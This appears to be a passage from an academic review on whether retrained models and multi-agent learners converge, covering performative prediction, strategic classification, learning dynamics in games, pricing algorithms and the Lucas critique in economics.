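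So waiting for the environment to settle can prevent the whole system from settling, because each retraining moves the app all the way to the best fit for the latest data. If the app moved only halfway, it would converge even with drivers who respond at once. This matches the two-timescale theory above, in which a slow learner takes small steps. Half steps don't help the website with ε = 1.2, because each retraining moves it away from equilibrium rather than past it.

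Brown and colleagues also simulate three equal groups of loan applicants, one responding to the current credit model, one to the previous model and one to the model before that. When feedback was weak or moderate, retraining every third round took fewer retrainings for the model to settle than retraining every round, but more time. In those cases, accuracy also levelled off long before the model's parameters did, so a forecast of accuracy could have been good while the model was still changing.

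They admit that an institution has no clear way to verify that its population follows a fixed response rule, let alone measure how sensitive that rule is. They therefore treat their theorems as conditional claims that retraining is sensible if the world doesn't respond too strongly.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) drops the fixed response rule and allows the data to depend in any way on all the models deployed so far. It also changes the standard for success, counting a sequence of models as stable if no single model would have had a lower loss on the data the sequence produced. This standard lets the models keep changing, so it is a possible alternative to Ånestrand's requirement of a constant policy.

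### Which side adapts faster?

The people a model classifies may be learning too. In *strategic classification*, they change their features to get a better result, as when loan applicants open extra credit cards to raise their scores. Researchers usually assume that the institution moves first, choosing the model that will work best once applicants have adapted to it.

Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, argue that the relative speeds of adaptation determine who leads. If the institution updates much more slowly than the applicants, they adapt fully to each model and the institution leads. If it updates much faster, it adapts fully to each change in the applicants' behaviour, and the applicants lead. Email spammers who change their messages weekly lead in this sense when the filter retrains every few hours, so they care about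 how many messages get through after the filter has reacted.

In one of the paper's examples, a bank predicts an outcome by multiplying a feature by a weight. If applicants don't manipulate the feature, the best weight is 1. But they can inflate the feature by up to 2 units, and their gain is the weight times the amount they add. If they add m units, the best weight falls to 1/(1 + m²), because an inflated feature carries less information.

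If the bank leads, applicants inflate by the full 2 units and the bank sets the weight at 0.2. If the applicants lead, they learn that inflating by 2 lowers the weight to 0.2 and gains them 0.4, while inflating by 1 leaves it at 0.5 and gains them 0.5, so they inflate by only 1.

| | Bank updates slowly and leads | Bank updates quickly and follows |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 2 | 1 |
| Weight | 0.2 | 0.5 |
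| Applicants' gain | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Bank's loss, apart from noise | 0.40 | 0.25 |

Both sides do better when the applicants lead. Zrnic and colleagues prove that neither side does worse this way in their logistic regression setting, and their simulations show a clear gap in some cases and none in others. The size of the benefit depends on the set-up. The bank's formula here has no constant term, so the bank can't just subtract the inflation.

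The proofs assume that each side has a single best response to the other and that the bank can find out how fast applicants adapt. Most of the results describe the limit in which one side is infinitely faster, and the simulations used 100 or 200 fast updates for every slow one. The theorems don't establish which outcome to expect if the bank adapts only three times as fast as the applicants.

To lead, the applicants must not only move slowly but also judge each level of inflation by what it earns after the bank has reacted. Applicants who look only at the current weight always gain by inflating more, so they end up at 2 units however slowly they move. Zrnic and colleagues define rational applicants as those who take the bank's reaction into account. As evidence that some people do behave this way, they cite research on ride-sharing drivers who coordinated to log off, waited for the pricing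 algorithm to raise fares, and then logged back on.

So the arrows and payoffs in a fixed causal model may not determine where the system settles. In the bank example, the graph has arrows in both directions between the bank's policy and the applicants' policy, whichever side updates faster. Adding the usual rule that each policy is a best response to the other gives an inflation of 2 and a weight of 0.2, which is wrong for a fast bank facing far-sighted applicants. The graph would pass the graph test in both cases, but to predict the outcome, its user would need to know how fast each side updates and what each side counts as success.

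### What real platforms show

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyses a randomised experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms. In spring 2022, the platform ran an eight-day campaign of short videos in which celebrities told people to go to bed. It randomly assigned 10% of users to a treatment group and raised the videos' ranking for them between 1 and 5 a.m. The boost ended for each user once one of the videos had appeared in their feed.

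Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 treated users with 100,000 controls. About 18% of the treated users received a reminder, compared with 2% of the controls. During the campaign, night-time use was 14.75% *higher* in the treatment group than in the control group, and total use was 2.18% higher. The difference in total use fell to about 1% after the campaign and disappeared after the sixth week, but night-time use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

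They propose that the recommender had underestimated some users' interest in celebrity videos. It rarely showed them any, so it got little evidence of its error until the campaign provided some, like the slot-machine program that never detects the other machine's improvement. Over the next eight weeks, the share of gaming videos in treated users' feeds was 3.9% higher than in the control group's, and the share of videos about books was 2.4% lower, although the campaign had promoted neither. Treated users who never opened the app at night showed no change in use.

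The experiment gives strong evidence that a brief intervention had lasting effects, but weaker evidence about whether the recommender or its users adapted. Luo and colleagues infer the recommender's learning from the feeds, without observing its parameters. In almost every category, treated users also played a larger share of the videos they were shown, which could mean that the recommendations suited them better or that their habits had changed. In either case, a fixed model with the recommender's old policy would have forecast no difference once the campaign ended. That forecast would have been off by only about 1% for total use, but by up to 7% for night-time use.

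*Deep-learning Causal Retrieval Optimization for Efficient e-commerce Distribution in Pinterest* (2026) reports that the rate at which a deployed shopping model triggers drifted down slowly from month to month, with no significant shift in user engagement. The paper mentions feedback loops that delay convergence after launch, but it leaves their analysis to future work and doesn't establish that they caused the drift.

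*Bridging Passive and Active* (2026) describes an online test of a recommender that suggests conversation starters. To weaken the feedback loop in which the system learns only from reactions to its own suggestions, the designers also used users' own queries. The number of different suggestions shown rose by 30.65%, while the number of days on which people used the platform rose by 0.04%. A fixed model of the old system could therefore have forecast usage well while missing a large change in what people saw.

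None of these three papers estimates ε or tests whether a model converges under repeated retraining. An older paper, *Performative Power* (2022), shows how much a platform's choices can change behaviour. It uses earlier estimates from search advertising, in which moving an ad from the second slot to the first raised its clicks by about 21%. That figure covers only one decision, so to tell whether retraining would converge, we would also need to know how much the extra clicks would change the next model.

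The video experiment comes closest to answering this question. The campaign's effects faded instead of growing, which suggests that the feedback between each user and their feed was too weak to keep amplifying those effects. But if treated users' data changed a model that serves everyone, the change would have affected both groups, and comparing them would not reveal it.

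## Do several learners in one environment settle down?

In most of the models in the last section, one side learned and the other responded by a fixed rule. When both sides learn, each learner is part of the other's environment. Goyal and Bengio (2020), in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, note that an agent's data can shift because the agent acts on its environment, because other agents act on it, or because the agent itself is learning and exploring. When several agents learn together, all of these happen at once.

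A fixed model with re-learned policies works only if learning is much faster than drift. This is a problem when two identical programs learn from each other, because each one's behaviour drifts as fast as the other learns. Slowing both programs tenfold doesn't help, because it slows learning and drift by the same factor.

### Two programs play matching pennies

Two programs each show heads or tails. The matcher wins a coin from the mismatcher if the two sides match, and loses a coin if they differ. The game is zero-sum because one program's gain is the other's loss. Its only Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies that neither program can improve on alone, is for both to show heads half the time.

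Let p and q be the probabilities that the matcher and the mismatcher show heads. Heads earns the matcher 2q − 1 on average and tails earns 1 − 2q, so heads is better by 4q − 2. Under a common learning rule called multiplicative weights, this advantage is the rate at which the matcher's log-odds of heads, ln(p/(1 − p)), increase. In continuous time, the two programs follow

p′ = p(1 − p)(4q − 2)

q′ = −q(1 − q)(4p − 2)

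Suppose p starts at 80% and q at 50%. The mismatcher moves towards tails to exploit the matcher. The matcher then follows it towards tails, the mismatcher turns back to heads, and so on. The equations keep p(1 − p)q(1 − q) constant, here at 0.04, so both probabilities keep swinging between 20% and 80% without converging to the equilibrium.

Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, prove that this is typical. They study a family of learning rules that pick the policy with the highest total payoff so far, minus a penalty for extreme policies. In any two-player zero-sum game with an equilibrium that uses every move, almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often, even if the players use different penalties. Learning preserves volume in the space of accumulated payoff differences, so a region of starting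 points can't shrink to a single resting point. These learners can settle in a zero-sum game only if it has a unique equilibrium in which nobody randomises.

Real programs learn in steps. Each responds to the other's policy on the last play, so both overshoot and spiral away from the equilibrium. If each play adds η times the advantage to the log-odds, the distance from the equilibrium grows by a factor of about √(1 + η²) per play while that distance is small. At η = 0.1, one circuit takes 63 plays and ends 37% further out than it began. At η = 0.01, a circuit takes about 630 plays and ends 3% further out, so slower learning delays the spiral but doesn't reverse it. Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, prove that this learning rule moves away from such equilibria towards extreme policies, even if the players' step sizes differ or shrink over time.

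So far each program has learned from the other's probabilities. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) covers players who sample their moves at random, and finds the same drift to the extremes. Once the policies leave any region away from the extremes, the expected time until they return is infinite. They therefore have no stationary distribution that gives such a region any weight, because that would require a finite expected return time. So treating the policies as object-level variables, as Ånestrand suggests, doesn't help.

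### What an average gets right

In the continuous version, the policies keep cycling, but their long-run averages match the equilibrium. The matcher's log-odds change at a rate of 4q − 2 and return to their starting value after a full circuit, so 4q − 2 averages zero over the circuit and q averages one half. The same argument shows that p averages one half. Both programs' earnings average zero, as they would in equilibrium. A fixed model that puts both policies at 50% therefore gives the exact long-run averages, although the programs never play that pair of policies.

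Mertikopoulos and colleagues derive the general result from regret, here the gap between what a player earned and what the best constant policy in hindsight would have earned. Under their rules, average regret after time t is at most a constant divided by t, whatever the other players do. For multiplicative weights with two moves, the constant is ln 2, so after 100 units of time, sticking to one policy would have earned either program at most 0.007 more coins per unit of time. In a two-player zero-sum game, the average policies approach an equilibrium as average regret goes to zero.

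The average passes the forecast test only if the period is much longer than a circuit. While p is near 80%, for example, a forecast of heads half the time will be off by 30 percentage points.

For programs that learn in steps, any fixed period may eventually be too short. *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey and Piliouras, 2019) analyses gradient descent with a constant step size in games like matching pennies. After some finite number of plays, at least one program is always playing a single move with certainty. The average policy since the start still converges to the exact equilibrium, though constant step sizes usually guarantee only that it ends up nearby. But each circuit through the strategies takes longer than the last by a roughly constant amount, so after T plays, the number of completed circuits and the length of the current one are both roughly proportional to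 √T.

Forecasts of the next 1,000 plays based on that average therefore get worse over time, even though the average itself approaches the equilibrium. Eventually a circuit lasts so long that most stretches of 1,000 plays contain one unchanging pair of moves. The same happens with any other fixed number of plays.

The intervention test gives a mixed result. Suppose a match on heads now pays the matcher 2 coins instead of 1, permanently. In the new equilibrium both programs show heads 40% of the time, and the averages over a continuous circuit also move to 40%, so the fixed model is right. Suppose instead that the payoffs stay the same but someone switches off the mismatcher's learning when q, its probability of showing heads, is 80%. The matcher learns to show heads every time and wins an average of 0.6 coins per play. The fixed model assumes the mismatcher shows heads 50% of the time, so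 it predicts that the matcher will win nothing on average.

The average passes the graph test because each policy responds to the payoffs and to the other policy. But it isn't a temporally abstracted model, because the policies never stop changing.

### How common is failure to settle?

Learning can also fail to settle down in games other than matching pennies. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, simulate the same kind of learning in rock-paper-scissors and vary the payoffs for a tie. When both players get 0 for a tie, the policies follow regular, repeating patterns. When one player gets 0.25 and the other gets −0.25, three of five listed starting points lead to chaos, meaning that tiny differences in the policies grow exponentially. With payoffs of 0.5 and −0.5, four of the five do. In the most sensitive case at 0.25, a small error in measuring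 the policies doubles about every 14 units of time. Regular and chaotic paths lie so close together that an observer can't tell in advance which kind the players are on.

Even on the chaotic paths, the average payoff equals the equilibrium payoff, though payoffs fluctuate more from play to play. Sato and colleagues also point out that when play follows a regular cycle, a player who can extrapolate the other's next turn will win more, so a regular cycle suggests a learner cruder than a person. They conjecture that sufficiently sophisticated learners will end up either at the equilibrium or in chaos, where there is no pattern to extrapolate.

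Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, generate two-player games with 50 moves each and random payoffs. Each player keeps a score Q for every move and updates it after each round:

Q(next) = (1 − α)Q + expected payoff

The player then chooses each move with probability proportional to exp(βQ). A high α means a short memory, and a high β makes a move much more likely if it has a small advantage. The policies tend to settle when the game is close to zero-sum and memory is short, and to cycle or become chaotic when the two players' payoffs are unrelated and memory is long. In the most complex case shown, a move can be frequent for a while before its probability falls to as low as 10⁻⁷².

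These players respond to each other's exact probabilities. Galla and Farmer justify this as an approximation for people who change their strategies much more slowly than they play. The chaos therefore arises even though the model perfectly meets the first condition for a good fixed model, that the state settles much faster than the policy changes. Galla and Farmer also compare their settings with values fitted to people in experiments and conclude that real decision-making may be near or inside the chaotic region, although most of those experiments used games with few moves.

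Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2017), in *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, look for a feature of a game that predicts when learners will fail to settle down. If two players take turns, each choosing the best reply to the other's last move, they eventually either stop at a pair of moves that are best replies to each other or go round in a loop. When the players' payoffs are unrelated, one game in eight has a loop if each player has two moves, as in matching pennies. With 30 moves each, 84% of games have at least one loop and 36% have no pair of moves at which play can stop. Competition makes loops more common. With 10 moves each and a correlation of −0.7 between the players' payoffs, only 2.7% of games have no loop.

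They then simulated six learning rules on 1,000 random games with 20 moves each, from 100 starting points per game. The rules ranged from simple reinforcement to predicting the opponent's next step. The share of a game made up of loops predicted how often each rule failed to converge, with a weighted R² above 0.75 for every rule. It predicts less well for a single game than for groups of similar games, and some rules, such as playing the best reply to how often the opponent has used each move, converge more often than it predicts.

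The two random-game studies seem to disagree about competition. Galla and Farmer find that learners settle most easily in near-zero-sum games. Differences in the learning rules probably explain the disagreement. A typical payoff changes a move's log-odds by about 0.001 in Galla and Farmer's simulations, compared with about 4.5 in Pangallo and colleagues' version of the same rule. Learners who react weakly and have short memories can settle on a mixture of moves. Learners who react strongly jump from one best reply to the next, and competitive games often have no pair of moves where they can stop.

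Neither study shows how often real learners fail to settle, because both use randomly drawn games and real games don't arise that way. Pangallo and colleagues list pricing by competing firms, auctions and internet traffic as complicated, competitive games, and say it isn't clear in advance whether these are stable. If they are, we need to explain what makes them different from random games.

### What no learning rule can guarantee

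*Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) shows that no uncoupled learning rule is guaranteed to converge to a Nash equilibrium, even in games that have only one. A rule is uncoupled if the way each player adapts doesn't depend on the other players' payoffs. Most learning programs are uncoupled, since they see their own rewards and perhaps the other players' moves, but not their payoffs.

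The theorem covers smooth, deterministic rules that respond only to current play. A later paper by Hart and Mas-Colell, *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, adds random experiments and a memory of the last two periods. Uncoupled players can then reach an equilibrium with certainty in the long run, provided the game has one in which nobody randomises.

The search can be very slow. Suppose each of two players repeats its move if the last two rounds were identical and its move was a best reply, and otherwise picks at random. With 30 moves each, there are 900 pairs of moves. If only one pair is an equilibrium, the players have to hit it by chance twice in a row, which takes about 810,000 (900²) rounds. For most of that time their behaviour is random, so a model that assumes equilibrium is useless.

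*Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) drops the restriction on what players know. It proves that in some games no rule, in continuous or discrete time, converges to precisely the set of Nash equilibria. The proof uses a degenerate game, and the result does not stop a rule from reaching some equilibrium. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) notes that the rule "go directly to a fixed Nash equilibrium" does so in every game from every starting point. It proposes that the real obstacle for natural learning rules is that equilibria can be too hard to compute.

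The result on uncoupled learners matters most for a temporally abstracted model, because it means a modeller can't assume that several such learners will reach equilibrium. The modeller has to show that the specific learning rule reaches it in the specific game being modelled.

A modeller can also settle for a less precise forecast. Learners with vanishing regret always approach, on average, the set of coarse correlated equilibria, which are probability distributions over combinations of moves such that no player would gain by committing in advance to a single move. Mertikopoulos and colleagues point out that this set is fairly large and can include behaviour in which players only ever use moves that are worse than some alternative, whatever the other players do.

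### What helps learners settle

In matching pennies, a little forgetting is enough to make the programs settle down. At η = 0.1, the distance from equilibrium doubles about every 139 plays. If both programs also discount their accumulated payoffs by 1% per play, it halves every 139 plays instead. Forgetting also introduces a small bias. In the version where a match on heads pays 2 coins, the matcher settles at 41% heads and the mismatcher at 39%, while the equilibrium is 40% for both. In other games, forgetting helps less. *Coupled Replicator Equations* finds that reinforcement learners whose memories fade can still show cycles, irregular bursts and chaos.

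Another remedy is for each program to extrapolate the recent trend in payoffs. Instead of adding the latest payoff to its total, it adds twice the latest payoff and subtracts the one before. At η = 0.1, the spiral in matching pennies then shrinks by half every 137 plays. Daskalakis and Panageas (2018), in *Last-Iterate Convergence*, prove that under this "optimistic" version of multiplicative weights the policies themselves converge in zero-sum games, not only their averages. So whether two programs settle can depend on a small difference in their update rules, which a causal graph of the game doesn't show.

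Shared interests more reliably help learners settle down. If both programs win a coin when they match, each step that benefits one also benefits the other, and they end up both showing heads or both showing tails. More generally, in a potential game, a single quantity rises whenever any player changes its strategy to improve its own payoff, so a series of these improvements can't return to where it began. Programs trained on a common reward play a potential game. Which stable outcome they reach still depends on where they start.

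In plain matching pennies, giving the two programs different learning speeds does not make them settle down. If the matcher learns 100 times more slowly than the mismatcher, its swings near the equilibrium are a tenth as wide as the mismatcher's, but both programs keep circling. The two-timescale theory requires the fast learner's resting point to move gradually as the slow learner's policy changes. In this game, the mismatcher's resting point jumps from always heads to always tails when the matcher's probability of heads, p, rises above 50%.

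Speeds do make a difference when each learner responds smoothly. Take three programs, where the first wants to match the second, the second wants to match the third, and the third wants to differ from the first. Suppose each program moves gradually towards a target, which shifts by s points for every point of change in the program it watches. If their learning times are T₁, T₂ and T₃, small disturbances die away when

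1 + s³ < (T₁ + T₂ + T₃)(1/T₁ + 1/T₂ + 1/T₃)

With equal learning times, the right-hand side is 9, so the programs settle only if s is below 2. With learning times of 1, 10 and 100, the right-hand side is about 123, and the programs settle for any s below about 5. For any given s, the programs settle if their learning times are far enough apart.

The learners must also be slow enough in absolute terms. In an example from *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*, two groups of equal size learn at different speeds, one three times as fast as the other. The system settles when both speeds are low, but becomes unstable or chaotic as they rise in the same ratio.

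### Two programs that set prices

Competing sellers increasingly let software set their prices. In a simple example of such a market, two sellers have no costs and can charge any whole number up to 10. In each period, 30 customers buy only from the first seller, 30 only from the second, and 40 from whichever is cheaper. The sellers take turns setting prices, and each seller's software picks the price that earns the most against the other's current price.

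If the rival charges 10, a program does best to charge 9, which earns 9 × 70 = 630. The rival then does best to charge 8, and the undercutting continues. Once the rival charges 5, charging 4 earns only 4 × 70 = 280, while going back to 10 and keeping just the loyal customers earns 300. No pair of prices is stable, so the prices fall from 10 to 5 in steps of 1, jump back to 10, and repeat this cycle forever.

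The averages no longer match the equilibrium either, because this game isn't zero-sum. If the sellers can undercut by tiny amounts, prices slide from 10 to about 4.29 and average 7.14, and each seller earns about 357 per period. In the Nash equilibrium with the same tiny price steps, each seller picks its price at random, charging more than p with probability 7.5/p − 0.75. The average price is then 6.35 and each seller earns 300. A forecaster who used the equilibrium to summarize the cycle would underestimate profits by 16%, however many periods the forecast covered.

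Modelling the two programs as a single agent also fails to predict their behaviour, though their high profits might lead a competition authority to suspect that they were acting as one. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* treats a group as a single agent when viewing its joint actions as rational and goal-directed successfully predicts its behaviour. A single agent that owned both shops would charge 10 in each and earn 1,000 per period in total, whereas the cycling programs earn about 714.

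The arrows are still correct. If the authority holds the second seller's price at 7 in the whole-number version, the first seller's program settles at a price of 6. In the records of the cycle, though, when the second seller charges 7, the first charges 8 half the time and 6 the other half. An analyst who predicted the response from those records would expect an average price of 7.

Two programs that value future profits could both keep their price at 10 if each responds to a price cut with one of its own. At 10, each earns 500. A program that cuts to 9 earns 630 for one period, but if the cut sets off the undercutting cycle, it lowers the program's profit by more than 100 per period afterwards. Depending on what the programs learn to respond to, the same customers and profit rule can therefore produce a constant price of 10, a cycle that averages about 7, or a random mixture that averages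 about 6.

Learning to be patient by trial and error takes a long time. A program that bases its price on both sellers' last prices faces 100 possible situations with 10 prices in each, so it has 1,000 values to estimate. If each value takes 200 trials, as it took to tell apart two slot machines with payout rates ten points apart, the program needs at least 200,000 periods. That is about 139 days if it changes its price every minute and about 548 years if it changes its price once a day. Its rival would be learning throughout, so many of the early trials would reflect behaviour the rival had since changed. At one price change a day, customers, costs and probably the software would change long before the two programs settled, so a fixed model of their settled behaviour would never match the actual market.

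## What have economies and ecosystems shown?

Economists have forecast economies with fixed models for decades, and ecologists have long modelled predators and prey as if neither could evolve. Researchers in both fields have since checked how far the people and organisms in their models adapt, and how much that matters.

### When people learn of a new policy

By the early 1970s, the main forecasting models of the US economy implied that a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting more inflation. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas argued that such relationships would change once a government tried to exploit them, because they depend on what people expect the government to do. This argument is now known as the Lucas critique.

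In Lucas's example, each supplier sees only the price of its own product. When that price rises, the supplier can't tell whether demand for the product has grown, which is a reason to produce more, or whether all prices are rising, which isn't. Total output therefore responds only to inflation that people didn't expect:

output gap = b × (inflation − expected inflation)

The output gap is the percentage by which output exceeds its normal level. Suppose b is 0.5 and inflation averages 2%, which is also what people expect. In a year when inflation happens to be 4%, output is 1% above normal. An economist with records of many such years will find that each extra point of inflation reliably goes with an extra half point of output. If the government then permanently raises average inflation to 4%, output stays 1% above normal only until people expect 4%.

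The slope, b, can change too. In Lucas's model, b is proportional to τ²/(σ² + τ²), where τ² is the variance of relative prices and σ² is the variance of the general price level around what people expected. If the two variances start out equal and a more erratic policy triples σ², suppliers attribute less of any price rise to demand for their own product. The ratio falls from 0.5 to 0.25, so b halves.

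Adding past inflation to the equation doesn't help. Suppose 60% of any unusual inflation carries over into the next year, and people know this. The economist will estimate coefficients of 0.5 on this year's inflation and −0.3 on last year's, which sum to 0.2. The usual long-run calculation therefore predicts an extra 1% of output for every 5 points of permanent inflation, although the true effect is zero.

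Errors of this kind can be large. Economists had estimated the effect of an investment tax credit by assuming that firms expected any credit to last. But firms that expect a credit to end soon hurry to buy machines before it does. Lucas calculates that when a credit is usually off for five years and then on for one, switching it on would increase the capital firms want by about 4.5 times as much as the standard method predicts. He adds that the true ratio is probably somewhat smaller, because his calculation assumes that firms adjust fully within a year.

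The models Lucas criticises hold people's behaviour constant. He proposes making the parameters of behaviour depend on the policy rule, which amounts to adding the arrow that Kenton and colleagues draw from the environment's rules to an agent's policy. So his argument counts against fixed models that lack this arrow and supports those that have it, such as Ånestrand's.

But Lucas also considers a defence of the older models that resembles Ånestrand's claim. According to this defence, behaviour will shift slowly after a policy change, so forecasts will be roughly right for a while. Lucas calls this hope "both false and misleading". Some changes have immediate effects. For example, people who know that a tax surcharge is temporary will keep up their spending from the first day. And when behaviour does shift slowly, a short-term forecast omits the eventual shift, which is still a cost of the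 policy.

Lucas nevertheless accepts that people usually adapt slowly, and he uses this to explain why forecasters did well with models he considered wrong. The forecasters kept re-estimating their equations and correcting them for recent errors, much like the learner with a constant step size in the tracking calculations above. A model maintained this way can forecast well for years and still mispredict the effects of an intervention.

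Lucas's own alternative works only if people know the new rule. If a government changes policy through a series of unannounced decisions, people find out gradually, and Lucas thinks nobody can predict their behaviour in the meantime. Neither of the two fixed models covers this period, just as neither covers the period after the slot-machine program's odds swap.

### How large a change do people notice?

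Central banks often adjust interest rates, and most adjustments don't make anyone think the bank has adopted a new rule. In *Modest policy interventions*, Leeper and Zha (2003) try to identify such changes, for which a model that assumes constant behaviour should be safe to use.

They divide the effect of a policy into two parts. The direct effect is what happens if people's beliefs about the bank's rule stay the same, and the expectations-formation effect is whatever results from a change in those beliefs. A policy adviser with a constant-behaviour model can calculate only the direct effect. Leeper and Zha's statistic compares it with the effects of the bank's ordinary surprises:

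Z = (total direct effect after K months) / (standard deviation of that effect under ordinary surprises)

If the absolute value of Z is near or above 2, the policy would look unusual under the old rule, and the adviser should distrust the forecast. Leeper and Zha call an intervention modest if that value is well below 2.

The statistic can be large even if no single month looks unusual. If each surprise has the same permanent effect, a surprise of e standard deviations repeated for K months gives Z = e√K, which reaches 2 after (2/e)² months. That is 9 months when e is 2/3, and 36 months when e is 1/3.

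Leeper and Zha simulate an economy in which the central bank switches at random between two rules, one with money growth of about 3% a year and the other with about 13%. People see the money growth but not the rule, and update their beliefs by Bayes' theorem. In one simulation, the bank raises money growth by two thirds of a standard deviation every month for four years. In another, the bank raises it by eight standard deviations a month for four months, for the same total.

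The small, persistent change does more damage to the forecast. People's confidence that the old rule still applies falls from 98% to 4%, and after four years their changed expectations have lowered output by nearly 4%, which cancels the direct gain. The sudden burst convinces them for a few months that the rule has changed, but they go back to their old belief once it ends. After four years, the expectations-formation effect on output is 0.17 standard deviations, compared with 3.5 for the persistent change. (In the first months after the burst, though, the constant-behaviour model is badly wrong.)

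A high Z doesn't always mean that beliefs will change. When the two rules are closer to those in US history, with money growth of 6.4% and 9.4%, the same persistent policy has a Z of 3.3 for output but leaves beliefs almost unchanged. A low Z can also mislead if people already doubt that the old rule applies.

Leeper and Zha study real policy with a model fitted to monthly US data from 1959 to 1998. In September 1990, the main policy interest rate of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, was 8.2%. Holding it there for four years would have given a Z of −7.1 for output, far beyond the limit. Raising it by three quarters of a percentage point for a few months would have been modest, with no Z beyond 1.5. Yet by the model's forecast, compared with the path the Federal Reserve actually chose, this increase would have raised the chance of negative growth in 1991 from 27% to 53% and the chance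 of inflation below 5.5% in both 1992 and 1993 from 36% to 57%.

So the model with constant behaviour can be used for nontrivial questions. But Leeper and Zha infer from how ordinary the policy looked that beliefs would have held steady, and they didn't measure beliefs. Since the Federal Reserve never tried the tighter policy, nobody knows whether the forecast for it was right.

### Did behaviour change when the Federal Reserve did?

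Around 1980, the Federal Reserve began to fight inflation much harder. The economist John Taylor estimated that it raised its interest rate by about 0.8 points for each point of inflation in the 1960s and 1970s, and by about 1.5 points between 1987 and 1997. Several studies found that models that ignore expectations were fairly stable, although Lucas's argument implies that they should have broken down between these two periods.

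In *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, Rudebusch (2002) tries to explain this by simulating economies whose people look ahead to different degrees. Each economy runs for 30 years under an early policy rule and 30 years under a later one. Rudebusch then fits a standard model without expectations and uses the Chow test to check whether separate equations for the two periods fit much better than a single equation for both. Even if nothing has changed, the test reports a break about 5% of the time.

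The test detected the change in policy only slightly more often than that. Across the economies and pairs of rules, the median detection rate was 6% and the highest was 16%. The estimated coefficients also changed little, so even a more powerful test would have found little of practical importance. Detection rates rose to as much as 45% when Rudebusch roughly doubled the effect of interest rates on output, to a level he considers fairly extreme.

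The people in these simulations know the new rule and adapt to it as soon as it takes effect. Their adapting makes little difference to the old equations, because policy changes of the size seen in US history have only a weak effect on how the economy behaves. Ånestrand's claim attributes the usefulness of a fixed model to slow change, but in Rudebusch's economies a fixed model works even though the agents change instantly. Rudebusch warns that the model might not suit policies outside the historical range.

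Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, argue that the Chow test is unsuitable because it assumes that the variation the equations leave unexplained is equally large in both periods, and a change in policy can alter that variation. In their simulations, a switch to a tougher policy rule cut the standard deviation of the unexplained variation in output from 1.79 to 0.88, and in inflation from 1.55 to 0.65, although the underlying shocks were the same size throughout.

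The ordinary test then detected the break in the output equation in 3% of simulations and the break in the inflation equation in 9%. A corrected test that allows for the change in variation detected them in 17% and 45%. With periods of 150 quarters instead of 82 and 61, the corrected test detected the break in the inflation equation in 78% of simulations, but the break in the output equation in only 12%.

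Lubik and Surico also test actual US data from 1960 to 2005. The ordinary test finds no break in the equations for output and inflation, while the corrected test finds one in each. The estimated break dates are 1980 for the Federal Reserve's rule, 1981 for inflation and 1983 for output. We would expect this order if the public adapted to the new policy over a few years, but a test for breaks can't establish their cause.

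The two papers also make different assumptions about policy before 1980. If a central bank raises its rate by less than a point for each point of inflation, borrowing becomes cheaper in real terms as inflation rises, and people's expectations can settle in many different ways. Rudebusch's method can't handle this case, so he replaces early responses that are too weak with a response of 1.1. Lubik and Surico use 0.4 for the early response. When they simulate a change between two rules that both raise the rate by more than a point for each point of inflation, even their corrected test detects the change only 16% of the time for output and 23% for inflation.

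A stable-looking equation is weak evidence that people haven't adapted, because adaptation often can't be detected even in decades of data. Rudebusch's finding that the coefficients barely move supports the older models more strongly, but it depends on his description of the economy.

Adding expectations to a model doesn't guarantee stability either. Estrella and Fuhrer (1999) treat the importance of the Lucas critique as something to test for each model, and Rudebusch reports that their later work rejected the stability of a strongly forward-looking model. Rudebusch cites similar failures in two other models that were supposed to hold under any policy. Temporally abstracted models carry the same risk, because adding an arrow from the environment to the policy helps only if the model has the right rule for how the policy responds.

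### Learners that leave an equilibrium by themselves

The central bank also learns. In *Escaping Nash Inflation* (2002), In-Koo Cho, Noah Williams and Thomas Sargent study a government that keeps re-estimating the relation between inflation and unemployment. It uses constant-gain learning, in which the step size, or gain, never shrinks.

In a version with simple numbers, unemployment averages 5% and falls by one point for each point of unexpected inflation. The government chooses an inflation target and misses it by a small random error. The public knows the target, so only the error is unexpected. But the government believes that all inflation lowers unemployment, and it tries to minimise the sum of squared inflation and squared unemployment.

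If the government thinks a point of inflation lowers unemployment by a point, its best inflation target is 5%. While the target stays there, inflation varies only because of the random errors, and these do move unemployment one for one, so the data confirm the government's belief. But the high target doesn't lower average unemployment, which would be 5% even with no inflation.

Now suppose a run of chance events makes the relation look weaker, and the government lowers its target to 4%. The public expects this, so unemployment doesn't rise. Let the random errors have a standard deviation of 0.3, and suppose the government's estimate comes to give equal weight to data from the two targets. The estimated slope is the covariance of unemployment and inflation divided by the variance of inflation:

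−0.09 / (0.09 + 0.25) ≈ −0.26

The 0.25 is the extra variance from having used two targets. With this slope, the government's best target is about 1.5%. Adopting that target produces more data in which inflation falls without unemployment rising, so the estimated slope moves even closer to zero and the target falls further.

Cho, Williams and Sargent call this an escape. Inflation drops quickly from its equilibrium to near zero, even though the economy's rules haven't changed. It then rises slowly, because once the target is steady, random errors are again the only source of variation, and the government gradually relearns its old belief from them.

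As the gain shrinks, the average wait for an escape grows exponentially, while the time the government needs to learn grows only in proportion to 1/gain. A slower learner is therefore much less likely to escape within any given period. But if the gain is moderate, a fixed model of the equilibrium could forecast well for decades and then fail within a few years. An observer who checked only for drift in the environment would get no warning.

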